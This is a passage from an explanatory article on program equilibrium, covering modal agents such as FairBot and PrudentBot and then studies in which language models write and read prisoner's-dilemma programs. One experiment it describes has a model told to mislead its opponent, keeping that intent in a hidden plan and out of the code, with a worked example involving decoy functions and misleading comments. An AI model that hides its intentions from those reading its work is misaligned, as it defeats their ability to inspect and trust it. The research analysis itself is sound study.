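FairBot is a modal agent, a program whose move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against the program itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, although they ignore their opponents. CliqueBot isn't, because it can treat two programs differently even when they always behave the same way.

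If both players are modal agents, the result can be calculated from their formulas without searching for a proof. The calculation has steps called "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement counts as provable at a world if it is true at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement counts as provable there, even a contradiction. The calculation evaluates both formulas at world 0, then at world 1, and so on until the moves stop changing. There is no regress, because each move depends only on lower worlds.

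When FairBot plays FairBot, both cooperate at world 0 because everything counts as provable there. At world 1, both cooperate again because each cooperated at world 0, the only lower world. The same happens at every later world, so the result is (C, C). Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction here. If a statement is true at every world where it counts as provable, it is true at world 0, therefore at world 1, and so on.

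When FairBot plays DefectBot, FairBot again cooperates at world 0, but DefectBot defects at every world. FairBot defects at world 1 and every higher world because DefectBot has defected at a lower one. The result is (D, D).

FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at world 0 doesn't affect the result, but it does limit what PA can prove. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent gives a stronger system called PA+1, adding the consistency of PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. PA proves a statement about modal agents' moves if it is true at every world, and PA+*n* proves it if it is true from world *n* upwards. PA therefore can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can, because FairBot defects from world 1 upwards.

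The moves always stop changing eventually. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* explains that a statement beginning with a box can change only once, from true to false, because each world has below it the previous world and all the worlds below that one. The calculation can stop when none of the box statements involved has changed from one world to the next, but two equal moves in a row are not enough.

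The worlds also help show when two definitions describe the same agent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents a FairBot based on an idea of Andrew Critch's. It cooperates if PA proves that, when the FairBot's own cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates. The post argues that this version makes it easier to prove that two FairBots cooperate, but *Is there only one FairBot?* lists the definition as equivalent to the original. Under either definition, a FairBot cooperates up to and including the first world at which its opponent defects, and defects at all higher worlds.

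### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points when it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this by also checking how the opponent treats DefectBot:

PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. So ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and the second half of the formula requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. In the calculation, the opponent must therefore have defected against DefectBot at all lower worlds except world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent.

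CooperateBot passes the first half of the formula at every world but fails the DefectBot test from world 2:

| World | Has CooperateBot cooperated with PrudentBot at all lower worlds? | Has it defected against DefectBot at all lower worlds except world 0? | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes (there are none) | yes (there are none) | C |
| 1 | yes | yes (there are none) | C |
| 2 | yes | no (it cooperated at world 1) | D |
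| 3 and above | yes | no | D |

PrudentBot makes the same move at worlds 0 and 1, but the calculation has to continue because "PA is inconsistent" is true at world 0 and false at world 1. From world 2 on, PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.

The DefectBot test ignores world 0 because FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot there. If the test required a proof in PA, both would fail it, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against a copy of itself. With PA+1, both pass at every world, so PrudentBot behaves like FairBot towards them, and they cooperate.

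The table shows all the results for the four agents, listing the move of the agent on the left first. The last column gives each agent's total in a round robin using the payoffs from the first section.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 0 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 3 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 4 |
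| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 5 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since it also cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does.

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot unless it tests how its opponent acts toward a third party. Suppose the agent checks only how its opponent acts toward the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't distinguish the two and has to cooperate with both. HonoreDB's entry in the 2013 contest used a similar combination of tests, but it ran its opponents instead of proving things about them.

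The choice of DefectBot as the third party still seems arbitrary to some people. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* argued that a program's choice should instead depend on whether its opponent would defect if the program did. The post's author then proposed a PrudentBot that compares the opponent's responses to its own provable cooperation and provable defection. But the author found that this version can't easily establish that FairBot would punish a defection, because doing so again requires assuming that PA is consistent.

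Exploiting CooperateBot can also seem unfair, because it punishes a program for trusting its opponents. Barasz and colleagues reply that this objection treats programs too much like people. In their example, someone with a cold could help the virus by going out and spreading it, and the virus could mutate and make the person seriously ill. The virus almost certainly won't do so, which makes it a kind of CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. If a player does care about the other party, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

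This argument defends exploiting CooperateBot as a rational choice, but it doesn't show that exploiting it earns the most points in a contest. In the 2013 contest, the sample entry and several similar programs cooperated only with opponents that cooperated with a CooperateBot. Under that contest's payoffs, an ideal PrudentBot would have got 1 point from such a program, while an ideal FairBot would have got 2. PrudentBot would have made up the difference only if the field had contained at least as many CooperateBots as programs of this kind.

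### Why no modal agent is best against every opponent

An opponent can reward or punish almost anything about a program. Barasz and colleagues proved that if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. So for any modal agent, there is an opponent against which it scores at most 0 points and a different agent scores at least 2.

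TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against it, but FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. This TrollBot is unrelated to the joke program of the same name in the 2014 contest.

Barasz and colleagues argue that nobody trying to win would write a TrollBot, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. But people have entered strange programs in real contests. At least one participant believed that an entry in 2013 defected against every opponent that cooperated with CooperateBot.

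PrudentBot can also fail against reasonable opponents. The Arbital article *Modal combat* claims that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is true for the four agents in the table but not in general. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with itself. But it cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, so it fails PrudentBot's test and the two defect against each other. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the test would also ignore world 1 and cooperate with the variant. Barasz and colleagues note that a stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable.

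However, no fixed proof system is strong enough for every opponent. For each number K, a modal agent called WaitFairBot defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does, so up to world K it is indistinguishable from DefectBot. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K upwards. If K is large enough, an agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defection by world K. It therefore defects against WaitFairBot at world K, WaitFairBot defects in return, and the result is (D, D). A FairBot that looked for proofs in PA+(K+1) would reach mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot but fail against one with a larger K.

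A modal agent may also be unable to treat two opponents differently when it should. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot, so every modal agent treats the two alike. But JustBot can be exploited, because its decision doesn't depend on how the opponent treats JustBot. A program that recognised FairBot's exact text could get 3 points from JustBot by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. Here CliqueBot's method of comparing texts works better than proofs about behaviour.

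### The software

Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, wrote a Haskell program that works out the result of a match between any two reasonably simple modal agents. The code is in a GitHub repository named `provability`. The 2014 preprint lists the repository under Bárász's account, `klao`, while *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter workshop version of the paper, lists it under the `machine-intelligence` account.

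Barasz and colleagues used the program to check their results, and it also helped them find PrudentBot. When they announced the preprint on LessWrong, co-author Patrick LaVictoire recalled that their best earlier attempt, an agent called Masquerade, didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. They found nothing better until they had the software.

According to *A primer on provability logic*, a computer can always decide whether a formula of this logic is provable, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for all long formulas. The formulas for modal agents are usually short, and the program handled all the examples in the paper. Jaime Sevilla also posted an implementation, titled *Modal logic in the Wolfram Language*.

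### From formulas to contest entries

In the announcement, LaVictoire wrote that one could "definitely do worse" than submit a finite version of PrudentBot, assuming the computer had a lot of resources. People linked to this post in the discussion before the 2013 contest. But such an entry was unlikely to win, because the contest didn't provide those resources.

The fast calculation works only if both players are formulas. Entries in the contest were Scheme functions, so a FairBot would have needed a theorem prover and a precise logical description of how Racket runs programs, including its timers and threads. It would also have had only ten seconds to find a proof about code that was probably not written to be easy to analyse. MimicBot, by comparison, could run its opponent with a single expression. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* who was considering a new contest suggested that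 the organiser's software could supply a `prove` function for all entries. The commenter added that entrants in a more basic contest would have to write their own.

Even with a perfect theorem prover, PrudentBot would have defected in most of its matches in 2013. It could not have proved that a random player would cooperate. It would also have defected against a working MimicBot, because MimicBot has a small chance of cooperating with DefectBot, so PrudentBot could not have proved that MimicBot defects against it. PrudentBot might have scored about as well as the hypothetical one-line DefectBot in the section on the 2013 contest.

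Finite versions of the agents exist. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a FairBot that checks every proof up to a certain length and cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, and DupocBot is a program of this kind. But this search is impractically large. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and a proof about a program that itself searches for proofs would be much longer. A practical prover would have to search more efficiently, but the added complexity could make it harder for other programs to prove things about it.

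A program with a limited search also needs a policy for when it finds no proof. FairBot and PrudentBot defect in that case. One reader of the announcement suggested that it might be better to cooperate with very long programs, since an honest but complicated program may be impossible to analyse in time. Others replied that this would encourage people to hide defectors in obscure code.

Another reader objected that defecting after a failed search means defecting against any sufficiently smarter opponent. The reply was that a sophisticated program can still be predictable in a particular match. For example, one variant of FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and of defection in a series of increasingly strong systems, and acts on the first proof it finds. Its behaviour is hard to determine in general, but FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with it because the proof they search for comes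 up early. On this view, a failed search is a reason to defect only because the opponent's author could have made the relevant proof easy to find.

The guarantee that nobody can exploit FairBot is also weaker for real programs, because it depends on the opponent running the source code that FairBot reads and on the logical description of the programming language being correct. A theorem prover that split text into lines the way the clones' check did in 2020 could have found a valid proof that Multicore's infiltrator was an honest clone.

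Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational players will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered "no, not yet", because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and even the finite versions might need enormous computations. They also thought that people's ability to read each other barely resembles this setting, and that applying the theorems to governments or companies would not be straightforward.

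### Other games

The prisoner's dilemma suits FairBot because it has one obvious outcome for two reciprocators to aim for. Many other games have several. Barasz and colleagues point out that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot would turn such a game into a bargaining problem without solving it. The Darwin Game of 2020 had this difficulty, since two programs designed to take turns still had to settle which went first.

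*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to any finite game and shows that some attractive properties disappear. In matching pennies, each player picks one of two sides of a coin. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary players are in equilibrium if both choose at random, but modal agents are deterministic, so players can only randomise over which agent to submit. The post proves that no equilibrium then exists:

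1. Consider a program that at each world makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world. A modal opponent's move eventually stops changing, and from the next world on this program wins.
2. The program isn't a modal agent, because it can go on changing its move forever. But a version that stops changing after some number of worlds is one, and with a high enough number it beats every agent in any given finite set.
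3. A player who picks an agent at random must choose from some finite set with a probability of, say, at least 99 per cent. The other player can then submit an agent that beats that whole set.
4. Either player can therefore respond to the other's strategy in a way that wins at least 99 per cent of the time. In an equilibrium both would have to be winning that often already, which is impossible.

The post solves this by letting agents choose their moves at random, with probabilities that depend on what they can prove about the probabilities of the others' moves. Every game then has an equilibrium, but this result is uninteresting because the players can submit agents that ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the original game.

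Another example is a prisoner's dilemma in which exploitation gives the defector more than two mutual cooperators get together. The players would then do best if one exploited the other, with each equally likely to be the exploiter. Modal agents can arrange this even if the players choose them independently. One player picks an agent at random, the other's agent identifies it from its behaviour at low-numbered worlds, and one agent then exploits the other. Making this an equilibrium is harder, because the player who would be exploited could submit a DefectBot instead. The post constructs such an equilibrium, but it requires agents that test their opponents on simpler agents, which test theirs on still simpler ones, with no upper limit on the number of levels. It also proves that no equilibrium with a limit can give either player more than mutual cooperation does.

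Games with more than two players pose a further problem because players can form coalitions. In the post's example, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if at least two of them propose it. Whatever the three pirates do, two of them can gain by agreeing to take the third one's share, even if modal agents play for them.

The post expresses uncertainty about whether these results count against modal combat as a model of coordination. A commenter called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" and preferred to study decisions with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A comment on Arbital's article takes the same view. It adds that there is probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents, and that modal combat is now mainly useful for illustrating a few basic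 ideas.

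## Language models that write programs for each other to read

Several entrants in the 2013 contest had ideas they couldn't get to work in Scheme. A language model can turn an idea into a working program in seconds and can also read an opponent's program. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner presented three experiments on these abilities. The first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. In the second, pairs of models wrote programs to play against each other. The third used scores from such games to calculate which instructions to the models would spread in a population.

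### Predicting what a program will do

The first experiment is the test from the opening section, in which twelve models predicted whether a strategy would always cooperate with a CooperateBot. The 239 strategies came from the Axelrod library, a collection of Python programs for research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ranged from 23 to 278 lines, and 85 made random choices. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running each strategy for ten turns.

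A name such as "Tit For Tat" can give away the answer, so they also tested two altered versions of each program. The masked version had no comments and a meaningless name for each strategy. For the obfuscated version, a tool also replaced function and variable names with random strings. Ten of the models answered each question twice, once with an immediate yes or no and once after reasoning step by step. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, reason before they answer by default, so they were asked only for an immediate yes or no.

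The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step by step | Obfuscated code, immediate answer | Obfuscated code, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 83.8 | 51.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
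| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | – | 83.4 | – |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

Reasoning step by step helped all ten models tested with and without it. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than a program that ignores the code and always gives the more common answer, which would be right at least half the time. The best scores are hard to interpret because this program could also score well. If 70 per cent of the strategies were cooperative, for example, always answering "yes" would score 70 per cent.

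Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of obfuscation minor, which is fair for the strongest models, but the smaller ones relied more on names. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy fell from 82 to 69 per cent, and the average across the ten models fell from about 83 to 76 per cent.

Some of the models' extra mistakes on strategies that use random numbers may have been due to chance rather than a failure to understand the code. A strategy that has a 10 per cent chance of defecting each turn will cooperate ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. Whether such a strategy counts as cooperative depends partly on luck, so a model that understands the code can still be marked wrong.

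Like the sample entry in the 2013 contest, the test checks only how a strategy treats a CooperateBot. A player needs to predict how the opponent will treat the program the player is about to submit, which can be much harder.

### Ten stages of rewriting

The two-player experiments used a single model, Kimi K2, for both sides. Each run had ten stages, and each stage went like this:

1. Each copy of the model received the program that its opponent had used at the previous stage, along with a full record of the earlier stages.
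2. It wrote a plan for its next program in ordinary language.
3. In response to a second request, it turned the plan into a Python function.
4. The two functions played ten turns. Each received its own source code, its opponent's current source code and the moves so far.

The opponent's code could therefore influence a player in two ways. The model could study the code at length, but only the version from the previous stage. The function received the current version, which it could only process in ways the model had planned in advance, such as by searching for certain words. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes avoiding this limit by having a language model interpret the opponent's program during play.

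One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the 2014 contest. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always contains one red coin and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for picking up either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking the other player's coin is like defecting in the 2013 contest, where a defector gained 1 point and its opponent lost 2. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose this game because models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they could write tit-for-tat from memory, whereas the Coin Game requires them to work out a spatial strategy.

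The model got one of three instructions, all of which told it to maximise its score. The payoff-maximising instruction added little beyond telling the model to defend itself. The cooperative one told it to maximise its score in the "most highly cooperative manner available", without deceiving or harming the opponent, but allowed it to defend itself against exploitation. The deceptive one allowed it to mislead the opponent and reminded it that the opponent would read its code. The model was told to use its plan, which the opponent never saw, to explain any deception, and to keep the explanation out of the code.

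Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran all six pairings of these instructions ten times in each game and charted the scores. All three types generally scored best against a cooperative opponent. The payoff-maximising type was the strongest in the Coin Game, while the results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing. Both other types exploited the cooperative type only moderately, and the deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents.

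### How much the programs used the opponent's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced which of a program's variables, function calls and conditions depended on its opponent's code, to find out whether the program used that code while playing. This use was highest at the first stage and then dropped sharply in both games. At the first stage the model had no earlier program to study, so only the program it wrote could examine the opponent. From the second stage on, the model could study the previous program and write a response to it.

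GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared each program with the opponent's previous one and classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as developed independently. The players were therefore still reacting to each other's code, but mostly to a version the opponent might already have replaced.

This makes the later stages quite different from the game Tennenholtz described. CliqueBot can deter a change in the opponent's program because it checks the text of the program it will play against. A function that ignores the current text can't respond to a change until the change affects the opponent's moves.

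In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler from stage to stage, and variants of tit-for-tat replaced most of the code analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these variants as nearly optimal and hard to exploit. But tit-for-tat does not need the opponent's source code, and as in the 2014 contest, an opponent can gain 2 points by defecting on the last turn. A program that looked for this plan in the opponent's code could punish it in advance, as some 2014 entries did by simulation. In the Coin Game, by contrast, the programs grew more complex until the last stage, when their complexity fell slightly.

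GPT-4o also classified each program's purpose. The cooperative type mostly wrote countermeasures and sometimes copied the opponent's logic, but seldom tried to exploit it. The deceptive type tried exploitation most often and was the only one to use feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. The payoff-maximising type mixed exploitation and defence.

These results show that the instructions influenced what the model tried to do, but they are weaker evidence about the code. The judge, GPT-4o, saw both the plan and the program, and the deceptive instruction told the model to describe its deceptions in the plan. It could therefore have recognised a feint from the plan even if the program would not have misled anyone.

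### A deceptive program in detail

A player's program can differ greatly from its plan. At the ninth stage of one Coin Game run, a deceptive player with the blue coins faced a payoff-maximising player with the red ones. The deceptive player's plan began with an analysis of the red player's previous program, which was greedy and predictable. That program usually headed for its own coin, but went for the blue one if it was at least two steps closer. It examined its opponent's code during play only to check whether the code accounted for the board's edges wrapping around, which the plan called "a meaningless flag".

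The plan was to exploit this predictability. The blue player's program would predict the red player's reply to each possible move and choose the move that gave it the greatest advantage. To hide this, the program would reuse the red player's helper functions to look familiar. It would also contain a decoy function with a simple greedy rule that it never followed, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved greedy method.

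The finished program has no decoy and no comments. The request to turn the plan into Python had forbidden comments, so the model could not have included that part of the deception without breaking its instructions. Only the borrowed functions and some bland names remained of the disguise.

The prediction does not work either. In outline, the program does this:

```
for each move that blue could make:
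    predict where red will go
    score = blue's gain from this move - red's predicted gain
choose the move with the highest score
```

The prediction of red's move depends on the positions of red and the coins, but not on the move that blue is considering. The program therefore subtracts the same number from every move's score, and would choose the same move without the prediction. It takes the red coin if that is one step away, otherwise the blue coin if that is one step away, and otherwise makes the first move in its list, wherever the coins are.

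Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present this program as an interesting case of a player searching one move ahead. That description fits the plan better than the program, which is close to the simple greedy rule it was supposed to imitate. The program also never reads the opponent's current code, so even if its prediction had worked, it would have predicted the moves of the red player's previous program.

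A single example can't show how often this happened. But if such errors were common, they would help explain why the instruction to deceive brought so little advantage. A stronger model might have implemented the same plan correctly and gotten a different result.

### Programs that look for similar programs

In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write a looser CliqueBot that would cooperate with similar programs, not only exact copies of itself. Two copies of the model each wrote such a program independently, and the programs then played 20 turns of the prisoner's dilemma. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a turn on which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

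These figures would fit eight runs of unbroken cooperation and two with very little. Two exact CliqueBots would do much worse if their authors had not agreed on a text. However, the request had also suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would have cooperated every time, even without recognising any similarity.

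The experiment also included no opponents that tried to exploit the programs, and some of the suggested tests look easy to fool. One was to count how often the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear in the opponent's code, but the programs returned the letters C and D and need not contain either word. Another was to treat a very short program as simple and perhaps cooperate with it, even though DefectBot is about as short as a program can be.

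### Which instruction spreads in a population

For the third experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner imagined a population of players that use Kimi K2 with one of the three instructions, starting with a third of the population for each. They measured the average payoff of every type against every other and applied replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows when it earns more than the average. If *x* is the share of a type, its rate of change is

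*x* × (the type's average payoff − the whole population's average payoff).

In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over and the other two died out, whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mixture.

An invented example shows how two types can both be stable. Suppose two cooperative players get 150 points each from a long match and two deceptive players get 110 each. When the types meet, the cooperative player gets 100 and the deceptive one 140. In a mostly cooperative population, a cooperative player averages nearly 150 points and a deceptive one nearly 140, so the cooperative type grows. In a mostly deceptive population, a cooperative player averages close to 100 and a deceptive one close to 110, so the deceptive type grows. With these numbers, whichever type makes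 up more than half the population grows.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable populations approximate program equilibria, but this is a much weaker condition than Tennenholtz's, which covers every program a player could switch to. Here a player could switch only to one of the other two instructions, and the calculation compared the average payoffs of whole series of programs. The choice of instruction was in equilibrium, but the programs kept changing. A hand-written DefectBot or an ideal PrudentBot might have done better than any of the three types.

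The payoffs were also estimated from a limited number of runs, whereas Duclaux and colleagues, who study populations of hand-written programs, have formal proofs of how every pair in their library plays. When two types earn nearly the same, errors in the estimates can change the predicted winner. The calculation also treats the payoffs as fixed, although in a real population the models could adapt their programs as the mixture changed.

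### Whether seeing the code made a difference

In their conference slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that language models have the ingredients to make open-source game theory a viable approach to safety in systems with many AI agents. The experiments support the narrower claim that models can take part in such games. They don't show that access to code made the players more cooperative, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't run the two-player games with the code hidden. The cooperative players were also instructed to cooperate, and all players had ten turns per match to reward or punish each other.

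Both players were copies of a single model from 2025, which may have helped them understand each other's programs. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with models from 2026. The original experiments cost less than 50 dollars in fees, so repeating them would be cheap, and a version with hidden code would be easy to add.

Another benchmark, *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), does compare hidden and visible code, but in a purely competitive setting. Language models revise a program over 15 rounds to beat an opponent's program at games such as poker. They normally can't see the opponent's code. For Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory, Yang and colleagues also ran a version that let each model read its opponent's code from the previous round.

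| Model | Rounds won with visible code | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code least often and was the only model to improve. Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection does not necessarily bring an advantage. Reading may still help, because one model can only win more rounds if the others win fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have lost more ground if it hadn't read its opponent's code.

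The changes may also be due to chance. Each model played about 300 rounds with visible code. Differences of three or four points would be unremarkable over that many independent rounds, and these rounds were not independent, because each model kept building on its earlier program. The figures for hidden code also imply that GPT-5 won more rounds than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is puzzling because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead in the benchmark's main Core War ratings, with 1,641 points to 1,199.

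Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) found better evidence in *Code-Space Response Oracles* that a model can benefit from reading code. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a collection of programs to play repeated rock-paper-scissors. At each of 20 steps, the model wrote a program to beat the best mixture of the existing ones. In one version of the experiment, it received those programs' source code, and in another, descriptions of what they did.

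Hennes and colleagues then tested the results against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, in matches of 1,000 throws. The collection written from source code won by an average of 160 points, compared with 99 for the one written from descriptions. In its worst match-up, the source-code collection lost by 38 points, slightly more than the other's 32. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs based on descriptions varied a lot. The model had not read the code of the 43 test opponents, so the experiment tests whether studying code leads to better programs in general. Neither rock-paper-scissors nor Core War allows both players to gain by cooperating.

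### Programs written without seeing the opponent's

Models can also write cooperative programs without seeing the opponent's code. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and turned these into Python programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 turns and could react only to past moves.

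*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received three styles of request. The simulated populations had twelve members, and successful members gradually replaced the others until only one attitude was left. The aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 per cent of simulations, depending on the model and the style of request. Each attitude would take over in a third of simulations if all three started with four members and success made no difference.

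When eight of the twelve members started out aggressive, the aggressive attitude won between 12 and 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance. It did better when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite, reaching 77 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such errors can set off rounds of retaliation between programs that would otherwise cooperate.

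These results make it harder to credit readable code for the success of the cooperative type in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prisoner's dilemma. In a long enough match, cooperative programs can do well just by responding to what the opponent does. But the result may not hold for larger groups. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different kind of selection, found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

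### One-shot dilemmas and other ways to sustain cooperation

Program equilibrium is most interesting when players meet only once, so repetition can't help them cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the 2013 contest. The models chose their moves directly, could not read anything about each other, and were told to maximise their own points.

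The recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a version of Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested both with and without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

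- With repetition, the same two players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners each round and saw how their new partner had acted before. In one version they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had acted.
- With mediation, a player could let a mediator choose its move. The mediator knew who else had delegated and followed a plan that everyone could see.
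- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use. The table shows how far each mechanism moved the players from universal defection (0) towards universal cooperation (100). The last column gives the result after replicator dynamics had increased the share of the more successful models. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this result for reputation.

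| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

They proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of mechanism, although for the reputation system with the shorter record they showed this only for a weaker kind of equilibrium. So the large differences came from how the models played, not from what was possible in theory. The models cooperated slightly less when they could see the longer record, so the extra information seemed to hurt. Without a mechanism, selection removed the few cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it mostly removed models that handled the mechanism badly, such as GPT-4o, and cooperation became almost universal.

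The row for repetition is the right comparison for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prisoner's dilemma, because their programs also met for several turns. The closest counterpart to program equilibrium is mediation. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating to this mediator has the same effect as submitting a CliqueBot, since each player cooperates only if the other has made the same commitment. But the players don't have to guess which text to submit, because they have already voted on a mediator.

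Tewolde and colleagues did not include source-reading programs in the mechanisms they tested. Glass suggests adding a mechanism in which players publish their strategies. He argues that models defect in one-shot games partly because they can't see the opponent's policy, and that the same reasoning leads them to cooperate conditionally once they can. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments can't confirm this, because their players always had several turns in which to retaliate.

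## Language models that interpret an opponent's strategy

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a language model wrote a program in advance, and during the match the program could examine its opponent only in ways the model had planned. In two other studies, a model instead interprets the opponent's strategy and acts on that interpretation. In one, the model rewrites a player's program to suit the program it will face. In the other, the strategies are short prose documents, and the model reads both players' documents and chooses the move.

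### Fitting one program to another

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes writing each player's policy as a Python program, which a language model can read and which is much shorter than a neural network's list of parameters. Many game-playing agents are neural networks, and one network can't usefully read the millions of numerical parameters that make up another. Very different lists of parameters can describe the same behaviour, because rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list but not the moves. A network that could take in its opponent's parameters would also have to be very large, and the opponent would then have to grow to read it.

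The two players take turns to update their programs. A turn goes like this:

1. A language model receives the other player's program, which stays fixed for now, and writes a program in response.
2. The software runs the new program in isolation. If it crashes, the model receives the error report.
3. The program plays several games with the fixed program, and the model receives a record of the positions, moves and rewards.
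4. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to revise the model's instructions.
5. The model writes a new version, and after a set number of versions it is the other player's turn.

At the end, the procedure returns the pair of programs with the highest combined reward so far, which need not be the last pair.

The model therefore interprets the opponent's code only while writing or revising a program. The finished program receives the history of the game but not the opponent's code, so it can't respond if the opponent later submits a different program.

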